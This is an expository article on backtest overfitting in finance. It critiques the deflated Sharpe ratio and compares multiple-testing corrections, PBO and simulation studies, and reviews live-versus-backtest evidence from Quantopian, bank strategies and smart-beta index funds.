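In *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019), López de Prado argues that readers can judge a researcher's best result only if they also see the results the researcher discarded. He gives a real example of this disclosure, using the full set of trials behind one investment strategy to estimate its DSR. Readers still have to trust that the set is complete. They also can't check the estimate against any AQR fund's later returns, because AQR, the fund manager that hosts the paper, says the paper doesn't relate to any product it offers.

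The encyclopedia article describes a template for such disclosures. For each group of trials, the researcher reports the number of strategies, the Sharpe ratio, the skewness and kurtosis, the number of observations, the threshold and the DSR. In the article's illustration, only one of 26 groups has a DSR above 0.95. A plot of all the trials shows that one strategy in this group did far better than similar ones, and the article concludes that it is probably false. This is a judgement call, because the outlier could also be the one idea that works. An investor who saw only the group's DSR would have had no reason to question the strategy.

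Readers can also check the arithmetic when a paper discloses its inputs. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports a DSR of 0.978 for a strategy on Chinese shares, based on an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.63 against a threshold of 0.93, about 50 trials and 756 daily returns. Together with the paper's skewness and kurtosis, these figures give a DSR of about 0.88, below the usual pass mark.

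### Objections and a restatement

People often misread the DSR as the probability that a strategy works. The blog post concludes from 0.8997 that there is a 90% chance that the strategy has a positive Sharpe ratio, and Bailey and López de Prado use similar wording in their 2021 article. But the DSR is one minus a p-value, so it describes how surprising the score would be if the strategy were a fluke. The chance that the strategy works also depends on what share of similar strategies work. In an example from *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a set of third-party notes on the later paper discussed below, one fund in ten has skill, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, and a fund with a PSR of 0.966 still has a 36% chance of having no skill.

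The result is also sensitive to V. Over five years, the Sharpe ratios of independent, worthless strategies should have a variance of about 0.20, but the example assumes 0.50. The trials therefore differ by more than estimation error, which suggests that some are truly better than others, but the formula counts the whole spread as luck. With a variance of 0.20, the annual threshold is 1.13 and the DSR is 0.993, so the strategy passes easily. Dehkordi and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating V from the length of the data. One argument for using the observed spread is that it can include kinds of luck that the simple error formula leaves out. If half the trials happened to hold mostly technology shares during a boom, they would score better for a reason that may not recur. An investor can compute the DSR both ways, and should be wary if the strategy passes with one variance but not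 the other.

This sensitivity undermines a well-known warning. Bailey and López de Prado write in their 2021 article that, for a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years, confidence falls below 95% after three independent trials. That is true only if V is above 0.3, but the Sharpe ratios of worthless strategies measured over ten years have a variance of about 0.10. With that variance, it takes nine trials for confidence to fall below 95%, and the chance that the best of three worthless strategies reaches a ratio of 1 is about 0.2%.

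Another objection is that the original DSR is too strict. Its benchmark is the average Sharpe ratio that the best trial would have if every strategy were worthless, and the winner must beat that by 1.64 times the standard error of a single strategy's Sharpe ratio. But the standard deviation of the best of 100 draws is only 0.43 times that of a single draw. If 100 independent, worthless strategies have normal returns over five years, the best one passes in about 0.15% of searches, not the 5% one would expect from a pass mark of 0.95.

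This strictness gives the test low power. In such a search, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 reaches the pass mark, an estimated ratio of 1.87, only about 3% of the time. The same strategy would pass a test with a true 5% error rate about 15% of the time, and it would pass about 72% of the time if it were the only trial. Most of the loss therefore comes from having 100 trials and only five years of data.

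*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026), the journal version of *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, restated the method for returns that are both non-normal and correlated over time. According to the third-party notes, the restatement loosens the test in two ways. It computes the standard error as if the true ratio equalled the benchmark, and for the DSR it divides by the standard deviation of the best of N trials. The first change raises the PSR of the two-year fund from 0.913 to 0.966, even with some allowance for correlation over time, because skewness and kurtosis drop out when the benchmark is zero. With the second, the DSR in the worked example becomes about 0.99, so the strategy that failed the 2014 test passes the 2026 one on the same data. An exact calculation gives a 98% chance that the best of 100 worthless strategies with that spread would stay below 2.5.

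The assumption of zero skill can also make the test too lenient. If all 100 trials hold stocks most of the time, they share the market's return, and a true Sharpe ratio of 0.4 may require no skill. Adding 0.4 to the threshold lowers the DSR under the 2014 formula from 0.90 to 0.71. The remedy is to measure returns relative to an index the investor could have bought instead.

Finally, a fixed pass mark doesn't account for what the investor stands to lose. An investor who can start with a small sum and stop after a bad year could reasonably accept a DSR of 0.90, while a pension fund committing money for a decade might want one well above 0.95. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), which uses the DSR as one of four conditions for accepting a strategy, argues that researchers should study the acceptance rule itself, including how much it costs. Reporting the test's power along with the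 verdict would at least show when a strategy had little chance of passing.

### Errors that all the trials share

Even with a complete record of trials, the DSR can't detect look-ahead bias. V measures only how much the trials' Sharpe ratios differ, so a leak that adds the same amount to every ratio doesn't change the threshold. If a programming error adds 1.0 to each of the 100 annual ratios, the best trial's ratio rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and its DSR from 0.90 to 0.998. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* cautions that the DSR can't correct biases that affect every configuration equally. At least one strategy that researchers deliberately built on future prices has passed it.

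The DSR also cannot detect that market conditions have changed. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Sharpe Stability Ratio* notes that the PSR cannot distinguish persistent skill from skill that comes and goes. The 2014 formula doesn't use the order of the returns, so shuffling the 1,250 days leaves the DSR at 0.90. A strategy that earned all its profit in the first two years, before competitors copied it, can have the same DSR as one that is still making money.

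## Other corrections for multiple testing, and how they perform when the truth is known

The deflated Sharpe ratio reduces a search to two numbers, the count of independent trials and the variance of their scores. Both are hard to estimate when the trials resemble one another. A researcher who has kept the daily returns of every trial can instead use them to simulate how well the best of her strategies would have done by luck. This accounts for the correlations between trials, because the returns already contain them.

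### Resampling the whole search

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, turned this idea into a test of whether the best strategy really beats a benchmark such as cash. For each strategy k, the researcher computes $\bar f_k$, the average amount by which its daily return exceeded the benchmark's over n days. Her test statistic is the largest of these averages, scaled by √n:

$$V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar f_k.$$

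A computer then builds an artificial history by drawing days at random from the record. It draws runs of consecutive days, so that calm and turbulent spells stay together, and it uses the same days for every strategy, so that strategies that usually win together still do. Each strategy has a new average in this history, $\bar f_k^*$. Subtracting the old average removes any real edge and leaves only luck:

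$$V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar f_k^* - \bar f_k).$$

Suppose she repeats this 500 times and V* exceeds V in 60 of the histories. The p-value is then 60/500 = 0.12, which is too high to rule out luck.

The best-known application of the Reality Check is to technical trading rules, which trade on patterns in past prices. Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron reported in 1992 that all 26 of the rules they tried beat cash on the Dow Jones index between 1897 and 1986. But traders may have remembered those 26 because they had done well on the same prices, and forgotten thousands of others. Sullivan, Timmermann and White therefore ran the Reality Check on 7,846 rules, including moving averages and rules based on trading volume (*Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, 1999). The table gives the best rule's result in each period, before trading costs.

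| Data | Best rule's mean return per year | p-value if it were the only rule | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.91 |

Luck in choosing among these rules cannot explain the result over the first 90 years. In the later data, the best rule still looks significant when tested alone, but a search of this size would often find one as good by chance. Ten years is a short record for judging the best of 7,846 rules, so the 0.34 doesn't show that every rule had stopped working.

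The early result also doesn't mean that anyone could have made the money. Over the full century, the best rule, a five-day moving average, produced 6,310 trades with an average gain of 0.29%, so costs above 0.29% per trade would have wiped out the profit. An investor in 1897 also couldn't have known which rule would win. Sullivan and colleagues simulated an investor who switched every day to the rule with the best record so far. This investor earned 14.9% a year before costs, compared with 17.2% for the five-day rule.

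The Reality Check can be too strict when a search includes strategies that have no chance of winning. Suppose a researcher tests ten independent, equally volatile rules and the best has a t-statistic of 3. If all ten were worthless, the best would reach 3 only 1.3% of the time. She then adds 990 rules that trade so often that costs guarantee a loss. The Reality Check treats every rule as if it exactly matched the benchmark, so the p-value rises from 1.3% to about 74%.

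Hansen's 2005 Superior Predictive Ability test addresses this by re-centring the null distribution. Rules that have clearly done badly keep their low averages in the artificial histories, so they rarely produce the maximum and the p-value stays close to 1.3%. Yin and colleagues note that re-centring gives the test more power. They also describe a stepwise extension by Romano and Wolf that identifies every strategy that beats the benchmark, whereas White's test covers only the best one.

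Like the deflated Sharpe ratio, all these tests correct only for the trials that the researcher includes, as Sullivan and colleagues warn.

### Stricter significance levels

A researcher who has only a list of p-values can still correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number. With ten strategies and a 5% level, each strategy needs a p-value of at most 0.005, and the chance of one or more false acceptances is at most 10 × 0.005, or 5%. This bound holds however the strategies are correlated, but the correction is stricter than necessary when they are close variants.

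Holm's method gives the same guarantee and accepts at least as many strategies. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

False-discovery-rate control limits the expected share of false strategies among those accepted, whereas the other two corrections limit the chance of accepting any false one. In the usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, she finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/10, and accepts the k strategies with the smallest p-values. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

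Suppose the five smallest of her ten p-values are 0.001, 0.0052, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.040, and the rest are above 0.2. She would accept five strategies without correction, four with false-discovery-rate control, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. A fund that plans to hold many strategies can tolerate a few bad ones and might reasonably use the false-discovery rate. An investor who will put all his money into one strategy has more reason to worry about a single mistake.

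Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* (2015) uses such corrections to calculate how much to reduce a reported Sharpe ratio. The researcher converts the ratio to a t-statistic and then a p-value, adjusts the p-value for the number of tests, and converts the result back to a Sharpe ratio. For ten tests on ten years of data, the Bonferroni version lowers a ratio of 1.5 to 1.35, 1.0 to 0.76, and 0.6 to 0.18. A flat rule such as halving every ratio would therefore reduce the strongest results too much and the weakest too little.

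Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) applied the same reasoning to a whole field. Researchers had tested so many return patterns (published rules linking firms' characteristics to their later stock returns) that a t-statistic of 2 had become weak evidence. They proposed that a new pattern should have to reach a t-statistic above 3. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course text, includes their finding that a threshold of 2 is too lenient.

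A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs 25 years of data for an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 3, compared with 11 years for 2. Yet a threshold of 3 is still a mild correction for a computer search. The Bonferroni correction requires about 3 for 19 tests at the 5% level, and 4.06 for a thousand.

### How often the winner falls below the median

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and two colleagues (2014) test whether picking the best backtest is a useful way to choose among a given set of candidates at all. They define the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the chance that the in-sample winner ranks below the median candidate on other data. They estimate it with combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, which tests the selection on many different halves of the same record.

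The researcher lines up the returns of all candidate strategies by date and cuts the record into an even number of blocks of consecutive dates. The *pbo* function in fynance, a financial software library, uses 16 blocks by default, which gives 12,870 ways to choose eight as the in-sample half. For each split, the program finds the strategy with the best score on those eight blocks and ranks it among all the candidates on the other eight. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks below the median on the other eight blocks.

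Here is a case small enough to do by hand, with three equally volatile strategies and four blocks. The entries are returns in percent.

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

There are six ways to choose two in-sample blocks. A wins on blocks 1 and 2 and on blocks 1 and 4, while C wins on blocks 3 and 4 and on blocks 2 and 3. In all four cases, the winner comes last on the other two blocks. B wins on blocks 1 and 3 and on blocks 2 and 4, and both times it also comes first on the other two. The winner falls below the median in four of the six splits, so the PBO is 67%.

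On the full record, though, the researcher would pick B, which never comes last on any half. The high PBO shows that picking a winner from half of this record is unreliable, but it is weak evidence about B itself. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) similarly notes that the method applies only to a choice among several strategies, so it cannot assess a single strategy with no alternatives to compare it with.

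Bailey and colleagues prefer their cross-validation method to a single held-out period because the choice of period can determine whether a strategy passes. They also object that holding out the latest years keeps researchers from using the data most relevant to the future. They cite advice against holding data out when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. Their method uses every block of data for both choosing and testing strategies. But the 12,870 splits recombine the same 16 blocks, so they amount to far fewer than 12,870 separate tests. In the journal version, Bailey and colleagues describe the errors in their estimates as relatively small.

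The PBO depends heavily on which strategies the researcher includes. If all 100 of her strategies are worthless, the PBO should be about 50%. If she adds 100 strategies that are certain to lose money, one of the original 100 will still perform best in the backtest, and it will almost always rank in the upper half on other data. The PBO then drops to nearly zero, even though the selected strategy is still worthless.

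A high PBO can also overstate the risk of choosing the winner. In the earlier example of 100 strategies with some real edge, the winner on the full five years has about a 5% chance of a negative true ratio. But each half of the record covers two and a half years, and a winner picked on one half falls below the median on the other about 32% of the time. *Backtesting and Validation* teaches a cut-off of 0.05, which would usually reject this search even though the winner is a sensible choice.

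### Worthless strategies that pass, and real ones that fail

With real prices, nobody knows for certain which strategies had an edge, so it is hard to measure how often these methods are wrong. In a simulation, the researcher decides which strategies work and can count each method's mistakes.

Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, began with worthless strategies. He simulated ten years of unpredictable daily returns, picked the strategy with the largest absolute t-statistic, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of trials. That t-statistic exceeded 1.96 in 5% of the simulations with one trial, 40% with ten, 92% with 50, and practically all with 100. The selected strategy's advantage disappeared on held-out data, even after 1,000 trials.

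He then compared four ways of producing 400 candidates from unpredictable data. For each, he used the correlations to compute an effective number of independent trials, a shortcut that many corrections rely on. The third column below shows the false-positive rate that this number would imply at a 5% level.

| Source of the 400 candidates | Effective number of trials | Implied false positives | Actual, in-sample | Actual, held-out |
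|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated signals | 400 | 100% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Settings of a trend-following rule | 5.9 | 26% | 64% | 5.0% |
| Settings of a boosted-tree model | 2.9 | 14% | 88% | 4.7% |
| Settings of a linear model | 1.7 | 8% | 36% | 5.4% |

The effective number is far too low in the last three rows, partly because the formula divides N² by the sum of all the squared correlations. If every pair of trials has a correlation of 0.6, the result never exceeds 1/0.6², or 2.8, however many variants the researcher tries, while the best score keeps rising. In a simulation with 500 such variants, the winning t-statistic averaged 2.56, compared with a prediction of 1.34 based on the effective number. Nikolopoulos also blames the flexibility of boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can fit the noise in a sample at almost any setting. A researcher who used 2.9 as the number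 of trials in a deflated Sharpe ratio would set the luck threshold much too low.

The held-out test does not require a count of trials, and its false-positive rate stayed near 5% in all four cases. Nikolopoulos counts significant losses as positives too, so an investor who accepted only significant gains would accept about half as many worthless strategies as that rate implies.

To see how many real effects the same test misses, Nikolopoulos planted one. After any daily move larger than a set size, the next day's return continued in the same direction by a fixed fraction of that move. The program chose a trading threshold on the first six of ten years and tested it on the last four. These are the percentages of simulations in which the test found the effect:

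| Share of the move that carries over | Moves above 1 standard deviation | Above 2 | Above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| 10% | 64 | 21 | 6 |
| 25% | 100 | 85 | 7 |

In the last column, even strategies with the strongest effect pass barely more often than worthless ones. Normally distributed returns move by more than three standard deviations on only about three days in four years, so the test has almost no data. A strategy for rare events can therefore be sound and still have no realistic chance of passing on a four-year record.

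Nikolopoulos proposes a further check that can detect some of the shared errors that the deflated Sharpe ratio misses. The researcher runs her entire procedure, from data cleaning to simulated trades, on artificial returns that offer no real profit. If the results are unusually strong, something in the procedure is wrong. For example, a program that accidentally uses tomorrow's price would fail the check because it would make money even on random data. The check can't expose faults in the historical data, such as a list of stocks that omits failed firms, because the artificial data don't have those faults.

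A held-out test also requires enough data to set some aside. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* examines what a researcher can do with only a short record. Each simulation has 40 candidate strategies with 322 days of returns, and five of the strategies have a planted edge. One investor always adopts the strategy with the best backtest. Another adopts a strategy only if it has a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95 and passes three simpler checks, such as remaining profitable without its five best days. If none qualifies, she adopts nothing. The table shows how often each investor adopted a real or a false strategy in 400 simulations.

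| True Sharpe ratio of the planted strategies | Best backtest: real | Best backtest: false | With the four checks: real | With the four checks: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 41% | 59% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 1.27 | 76% | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.54 | 99% | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.08 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second row shows the trade-off most clearly. A Sharpe ratio of 1.27 is excellent, but its expected t-statistic over 15 months is only 1.44. The checks eliminated every false adoption, but they also left the investor with no strategy in 95% of the simulations. In most of those, she would have adopted a real strategy if she had taken the best backtest.

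She could also avoid mistakes by adopting strategies rarely and at random, so the study compares the checks with a random rule that adopts the best backtest equally rarely. On average, the random rule has the same share of false adoptions as always taking the best backtest, which is 24% in the second row. The checks led to about 19 adoptions there, all of them real. If each adoption had a 24% chance of being false, the probability of 19 real ones in a row would be about 0.5%, so the checks do pick out better strategies. The first row is much less conclusive, with only about seven adoptions. About 40% of them were false, although the paper describes false discoveries as eliminated when signals are weak.

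The paper concludes that the checks are useful only when the t-statistic is below about 2.5. That figure is the planted strategies' expected t-statistic, which a real investor doesn't know. The best of the 35 worthless candidates would reach about 2.1 on average, so an observed 2.5 is no reason to skip the checks.

A second set of simulations added the same market return, taken from Chinese exchange-traded funds, to every strategy. When the program tested total returns, it rejected every candidate, including real strategies with an expected t-statistic of 4, because the market's swings were about three times as large as the strategies' own and made their edge undetectable. When it measured returns relative to the market instead, it adopted a real strategy of that strength 98% of the time. Without the planted strategies, a researcher would probably have concluded from the rejections that her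 ideas were bad.

Combining more tests doesn't necessarily help. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* comes from Minerva, a company whose platform combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the PBO, Hansen's test and two other measures into one score. On simulated markets, the combined score ranked a strategy with a real edge above one without in 98.9% of comparisons, and the deflated Sharpe ratio alone did so in 98.8%. In a pre-registered test on new market data, the combined score had a rank correlation of only 0.013 with later results. Minerva notes that few strategies in that sample seemed to have any edge left, so the test provides little evidence for or against the score.

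*How hard is it to pick the right model?* tests another method, the model confidence set, which keeps every strategy that is not statistically distinguishable from the best. In a simple trading problem, the method was not robust to multiple testing and needed a very strong signal to be usable.

Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco (2024) used artificial markets to compare several ways of dividing the data, including walk-forward testing and combinatorial purged cross-validation. In walk-forward testing, the researcher repeatedly chooses a strategy on past data and tests it on the period that follows. Combinatorial purged cross-validation trains and tests on many combinations of blocks and drops the data near each boundary so that information can't leak across. According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), the second method was better at limiting overfitting, though walk-forward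 testing remains the industry standard for realistic simulation. The 2024 study scored the methods by their PBO and deflated Sharpe ratios, which is weaker evidence than a count of false strategies accepted and real ones rejected.

### What a stricter bar costs

Whether a higher t-statistic threshold is worthwhile depends on how many of the strategies tested are truly profitable. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 strategies on ten years of data, and the profitable ones all have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, so their t-statistics average 1.9. She can set the threshold at either 2 or 3.

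| Real strategies among the 1,000 | Accepted at t > 2 | Accepted at t > 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 230 real, 11 false | 68 real, 1 false |
| 100 | 46 real, 20 false | 14 real, 1 false |
| 10 | 5 real, 23 false | 1 real, 1 false |

If half the candidates are real, raising the threshold means she loses 162 good strategies and avoids about ten bad ones. If only ten in 1,000 are real, she loses three or four good strategies and avoids more than 20 bad ones, but about half of the strategies she accepts are still false.

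In later work, Harvey and Liu replaced the fixed threshold of 3 with one that researchers derive from the share of false discoveries they will accept, or from the ratio of missed strategies to false discoveries they will accept. Researchers must also assume how many of the candidate strategies are real, and that assumption is hard to justify from a short record of weak strategies.

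## Live results of strategies chosen on their backtests

Outside a simulation, researchers have to wait for new prices to see whether a backtest was right. One strategy's later result is weak evidence, so a useful study needs many strategies, each with a known date after which nobody changed it. Researchers have found such dates for trading programs on a public website, strategies that investment banks sell, and the indexes behind exchange-traded funds (ETFs).

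### 888 trading programs

The company Quantopian let anyone write and backtest trading algorithms on its website, and it invested some of its own money in a few of them. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) used its records in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* to check whether good backtests led to good results. Quantopian's terms of use barred its staff from reading users' code, but they could see when a user had last edited it. Wiecki explains in a blog post that the team ran the unchanged code on prices from after the last edit. This gave them at least six months of live results for each of 888 algorithms. These results mostly involved no real money, because the program simulated the later trades as it had the backtest.

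In a linear fit, the backtest Sharpe ratio explained about 2% of the variance in the algorithms' live Sharpe ratios. The team reports that other common measures of backtest performance each explained less than 2.5%. Volatility, the largest loss from a peak and the use of hedging were better predictors. The more backtesting a user had done, the further the live results fell short of the backtest.

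The winner of Quantopian's first contest described his method in a forum discussion of Wiecki and colleagues' paper. He had searched the web for lists such as the best-performing stocks of 2013 and put those stocks in his algorithm, because the contest's backtest covered that period. He tuned only one setting. The algorithm did very well during the one-month contest but lost money when the market declined, reducing the $100,000 of Quantopian's money that it traded to less than $90,000. This is look-ahead bias more than selection luck, since nobody could have had such a list at the start of 2013, and counting his backtests would not have revealed it.

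The 888 algorithms may also be unrepresentative. A user who saw poor results and edited her code restarted the algorithm's live period, so the sample favours algorithms that users were happy with or had abandoned. These two groups would bias the live results in opposite directions.

### What six months of results can show

A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so the live ratios would look almost random even if none of the backtests were overfitted. The 2% therefore does not prove overfitting, although many readers take it as proof.

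Suppose the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of τ and never change. Each backtest covers b years and each live record covers l years, and their errors are independent. The two scores then have only the true ratio in common, so their covariance is τ², and the share of live variance that the backtest explains is

$$R^2 = \frac{\tau^4}{(\tau^2 + 1/b)(\tau^2 + 1/l)}.$$

With τ = 0.5, five years of backtest and six months of live results, this is 0.0625/(0.45 × 2.25), or about 6%. Even the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios would explain only 11%. The table gives the figure for other cases, all with a five-year backtest and no overfitting.

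| Standard deviation of true Sharpe ratios | Variance explained, 6 months live | Variance explained, 5 years live |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 0.35 | 2% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 69% |

A true spread of 0.35 would produce Quantopian's result without any overfitting, but if the true spread was 1.0, the backtests had lost nearly all the information they should have contained. Nobody knows the true spread, so we can't determine from the 2% whether the backtests were overfit. Guecioueur (2023) later studied a trading platform and found that machine-driven strategies differed widely in their subsequent Sharpe ratios even when they used exactly the same information. The same caution applies here, because some of that spread would appear even among equally good strategies.

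The link between the shortfall and the number of backtests is better evidence of overfitting. The noise in a six-month record does not depend on how many backtests the user ran, so noise alone would not make the shortfall grow with that number, but picking the luckiest of many backtests would. The link is still only a correlation, because users decided how much to test. Someone with a weak idea may need more attempts to make it look good, and a complicated strategy may need more runs just to get the code working.

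Wiecki also describes an attempt to predict live results from 58 features of each backtest, including the number of days the user had backtested. A model that combined many decision trees explained 17% of the variance in live results among the 20% of algorithms that the team had kept out of its training. That is above the 11% ceiling for a true spread of 0.5, but the test had fewer than 200 algorithms, so the true figure could be from about 8% to 28%.

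The more serious doubt is that the team tested the program on new algorithms but over the same dates as the training set. If the market fell during those months, hedged algorithms would have done better than unhedged ones, and the program could have learned this from the training set and applied it to the rest. The ten algorithms it ranked highest also beat the ten with the best backtest Sharpe ratios, but that comparison covered the same period. The team would need results from a later period to tell whether the program had learned to recognise good strategies or just the kinds that suited that market.

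In the forum discussion, Wiecki advised users to hold out the most recent six months, run the algorithm on them once at the end, and discard it if it did badly. This is a weak filter because a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good, has a negative ratio over six months about 24% of the time, and a worthless one has a positive ratio half the time. Quantopian required six months of live data before it invested, a number Wiecki calls rather arbitrary. The contest winner objected that picking the best live records from tens of thousands of users would bring back the original problem. He was right, because the best of 888 independent, worthless algorithms would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 4.6 over six months.

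### Strategies sold by investment banks

Short live records are less of a problem when a study measures the average shortfall, because noise raises some results and lowers others, so it doesn't lower the average. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) measured the shortfall for 215 strategies that investment banks designed and promoted to clients. The strategies follow fixed rules in shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, such as buying cheap stocks or holding currencies with high interest rates. According to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, which shares its title with the original paper, the backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. The live records are index values for strategies that clients could buy, not records of the clients' own accounts.

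In *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, LeCompte reports that the median Sharpe ratio of 215 strategies was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live. The typical strategy's ratio fell by 73%, and the fall was at least 50% in every asset class. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtest, whereas about half should have if the backtests had been unbiased forecasts. LeCompte notes that investors commonly halve backtested Sharpe ratios, but halving the median backtested ratio would still have given about twice the live median.

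Another 65 strategies had a negative live Sharpe ratio. If every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31 and 4.6 years of live data, noise would make about 54 live ratios negative. If every true ratio were 1.20, noise would make only one negative. Noise therefore largely explains which strategies lost money, but not why the whole group did so much worse than its backtests.

Selection luck could account for the entire fall if the banks searched widely. If a bank backtests 300 independent strategies over 10.7 years, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, the best should have a measured ratio of about 1.20. If the strategies are instead closely related variants whose estimation errors have a correlation of 0.8, the bank would need more than a billion of them to reach that ratio. Either the banks tried quite different ideas, or they improved each version using the results of the last, or something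 besides selection luck contributed.

Changed market conditions are one possible explanation for the fall, since many of the live records cover the 2008–2009 crash and its aftermath. When Suhonen and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the last three years of each backtest and the first three live years, the median fall was still 62%. These shorter windows still include the crash for some strategies, although Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), a blog post by researchers who developed the theory of overfitting, describes them as avoiding it. A strategy that went live in October 2010 has the crash in its three backtest years, and one that went live in early 2007 has it in its three live years. Even so, a gradual decline in the market's opportunities should produce a much smaller fall over a short window than over a long one, and 62% is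 not much smaller than the 73% found over the full records.

In the study, the most complex strategies, with many rules, filters and settings, lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio between backtest and live trading than the simplest. We would expect this from overfitting, because every extra rule gives the designer another choice to fit to past prices. Mathematical Investor attributes the complex strategies to large computer searches, but complexity is only a proxy for the number of trials, which outsiders can't count. Complex strategies may also depend on market conditions that are less likely to last.

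LeCompte reports that in four groups of strategies that Suhonen and colleagues examined closely, the return beyond what general market moves explain fell by about half after launch. It remained significantly positive in the three groups that traded stock-market volatility, interest rates and currencies. The fourth group bought cheap stocks. In the backtests, these strategies rose and fell with cheap stocks in general, but according to Alpha Architect that link disappeared in the live period. Poor returns on cheap stocks would not explain the missing link, because a strategy that holds them should move with them in bad years too.

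### Index funds before and after launch

An index fund follows a published rule for which shares to hold and how many of each. The company that writes the rule usually calculates how the index would have performed in earlier years and publishes those figures alongside the live ones, so anyone can compare the two.

Vanguard, a large fund manager, compared the backtests and live results of 370 indexes in 2012, using data from 2000 to 2011. According to ThinkAdvisor's *ETF Buyers, Beware of Back-Filled Indexes* (2012), 87% of the indexes beat the US stock market in their backtests and 51% did so after they went live. On average, they beat the market by 10.31% a year over five years of backtest and trailed it by 0.93% a year over the five years after launch. Joel Dickson, who co-wrote the study, told Institutional Investor in *Study Finds Many ETF Indexes Misleading* that the likely cause was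 "rearview mirror investing", the habit of building indexes from whatever had worked. Vanguard competes with the firms that launch funds based on such indexes, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The comparison also can't show whether an index did well in its backtest because its rule was lucky or because its part of the market had just boomed.

Huang, Song and Xiang (2024) tried to separate the possible causes in *The Smart Beta Mirage*. Smart-beta funds weight shares by a rule other than company size, in the hope of beating the market. Typical rules favour cheap, stable or recently rising shares. The study covers 238 such funds that invest in US shares and launched between 2000 and 2018. The funds' indexes had on average 157 months of returns before the fund's launch and 71 months after it.

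The researchers measured alpha, the return beyond what an investor could have earned from the overall market with the same exposure to its ups and downs. The indexes had an average alpha of 2.77% a year before the funds launched and −0.44% afterwards. To explain the drop, the researchers considered several alternatives to overfitting:

- **Fading returns for a whole style.** If cheap stocks in general had stopped doing well, new value indexes should have kept pace with old ones. The researchers compared each index with the earliest index of the same style. The new indexes beat the old by 2.74% a year before launch and trailed them by 0.93% after.
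- **Crowding.** If investors' money had spoiled the strategies, large funds should have suffered most. Alpha fell by 2.28 points for the larger funds and by 4.16 points for the smaller ones.
- **Publication.** Many of these rules come from academic papers, and other investors may have copied them. With only the years after publication included, alpha still fell from 2.56% to −0.46%.
- **Timing.** Sponsors may launch a fund just after its index has had a good run. But alpha averaged only 1.21% in the last year before launch, well below the average for the whole backtest.

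The evidence on timing is mixed. Research Affiliates, an asset manager, found in *Live from Newport Beach It's Smart Beta* that smart-beta indexes did extremely well in the three years before launch and that their outperformance peaked about six months before launch.

The evidence for overfitting is weaker around a fund's launch than around the release of its index. Huang and colleagues found that alpha fell by only 0.52 points between the year before launch and the year after, well within the range of chance. But the rule is often fixed before the fund launches. The average index was already three years old at launch, though half were less than about five months old. In their *Internet Appendix to “The Smart Beta Mirage”*, Huang and colleagues compared alpha before and after the index's release instead. It fell from 3.49% to −0.41% over all years, and from 1.79% to 0.29% between the year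 before and the year after. Both falls are statistically significant. One would expect a sharper drop at the date of the last change to the rule if the rule had been fitted to the earlier data.

Even so, the backtest results were better in the earlier years than in the years just before release. Selection luck doesn't explain this, because it should affect all parts of the backtest about equally, so some gradual decline probably contributed as well.

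Huang and colleagues also found larger falls in performance where the designer had more freedom. Performance fell most for indexes that combine several styles and least for value and growth indexes, which rely on the best-studied rules. The drop was larger for indexes that the fund's sponsor built or strongly influenced, and smaller for those that had to choose their stocks from an established index such as the S&P 500. Similarly, larger falls went with complexity in the bank strategies and with more backtesting at Quantopian. The three groups of strategies have different designers and different measures of freedom, so it is unlikely that something other than overfitting produced the same pattern in all of them.

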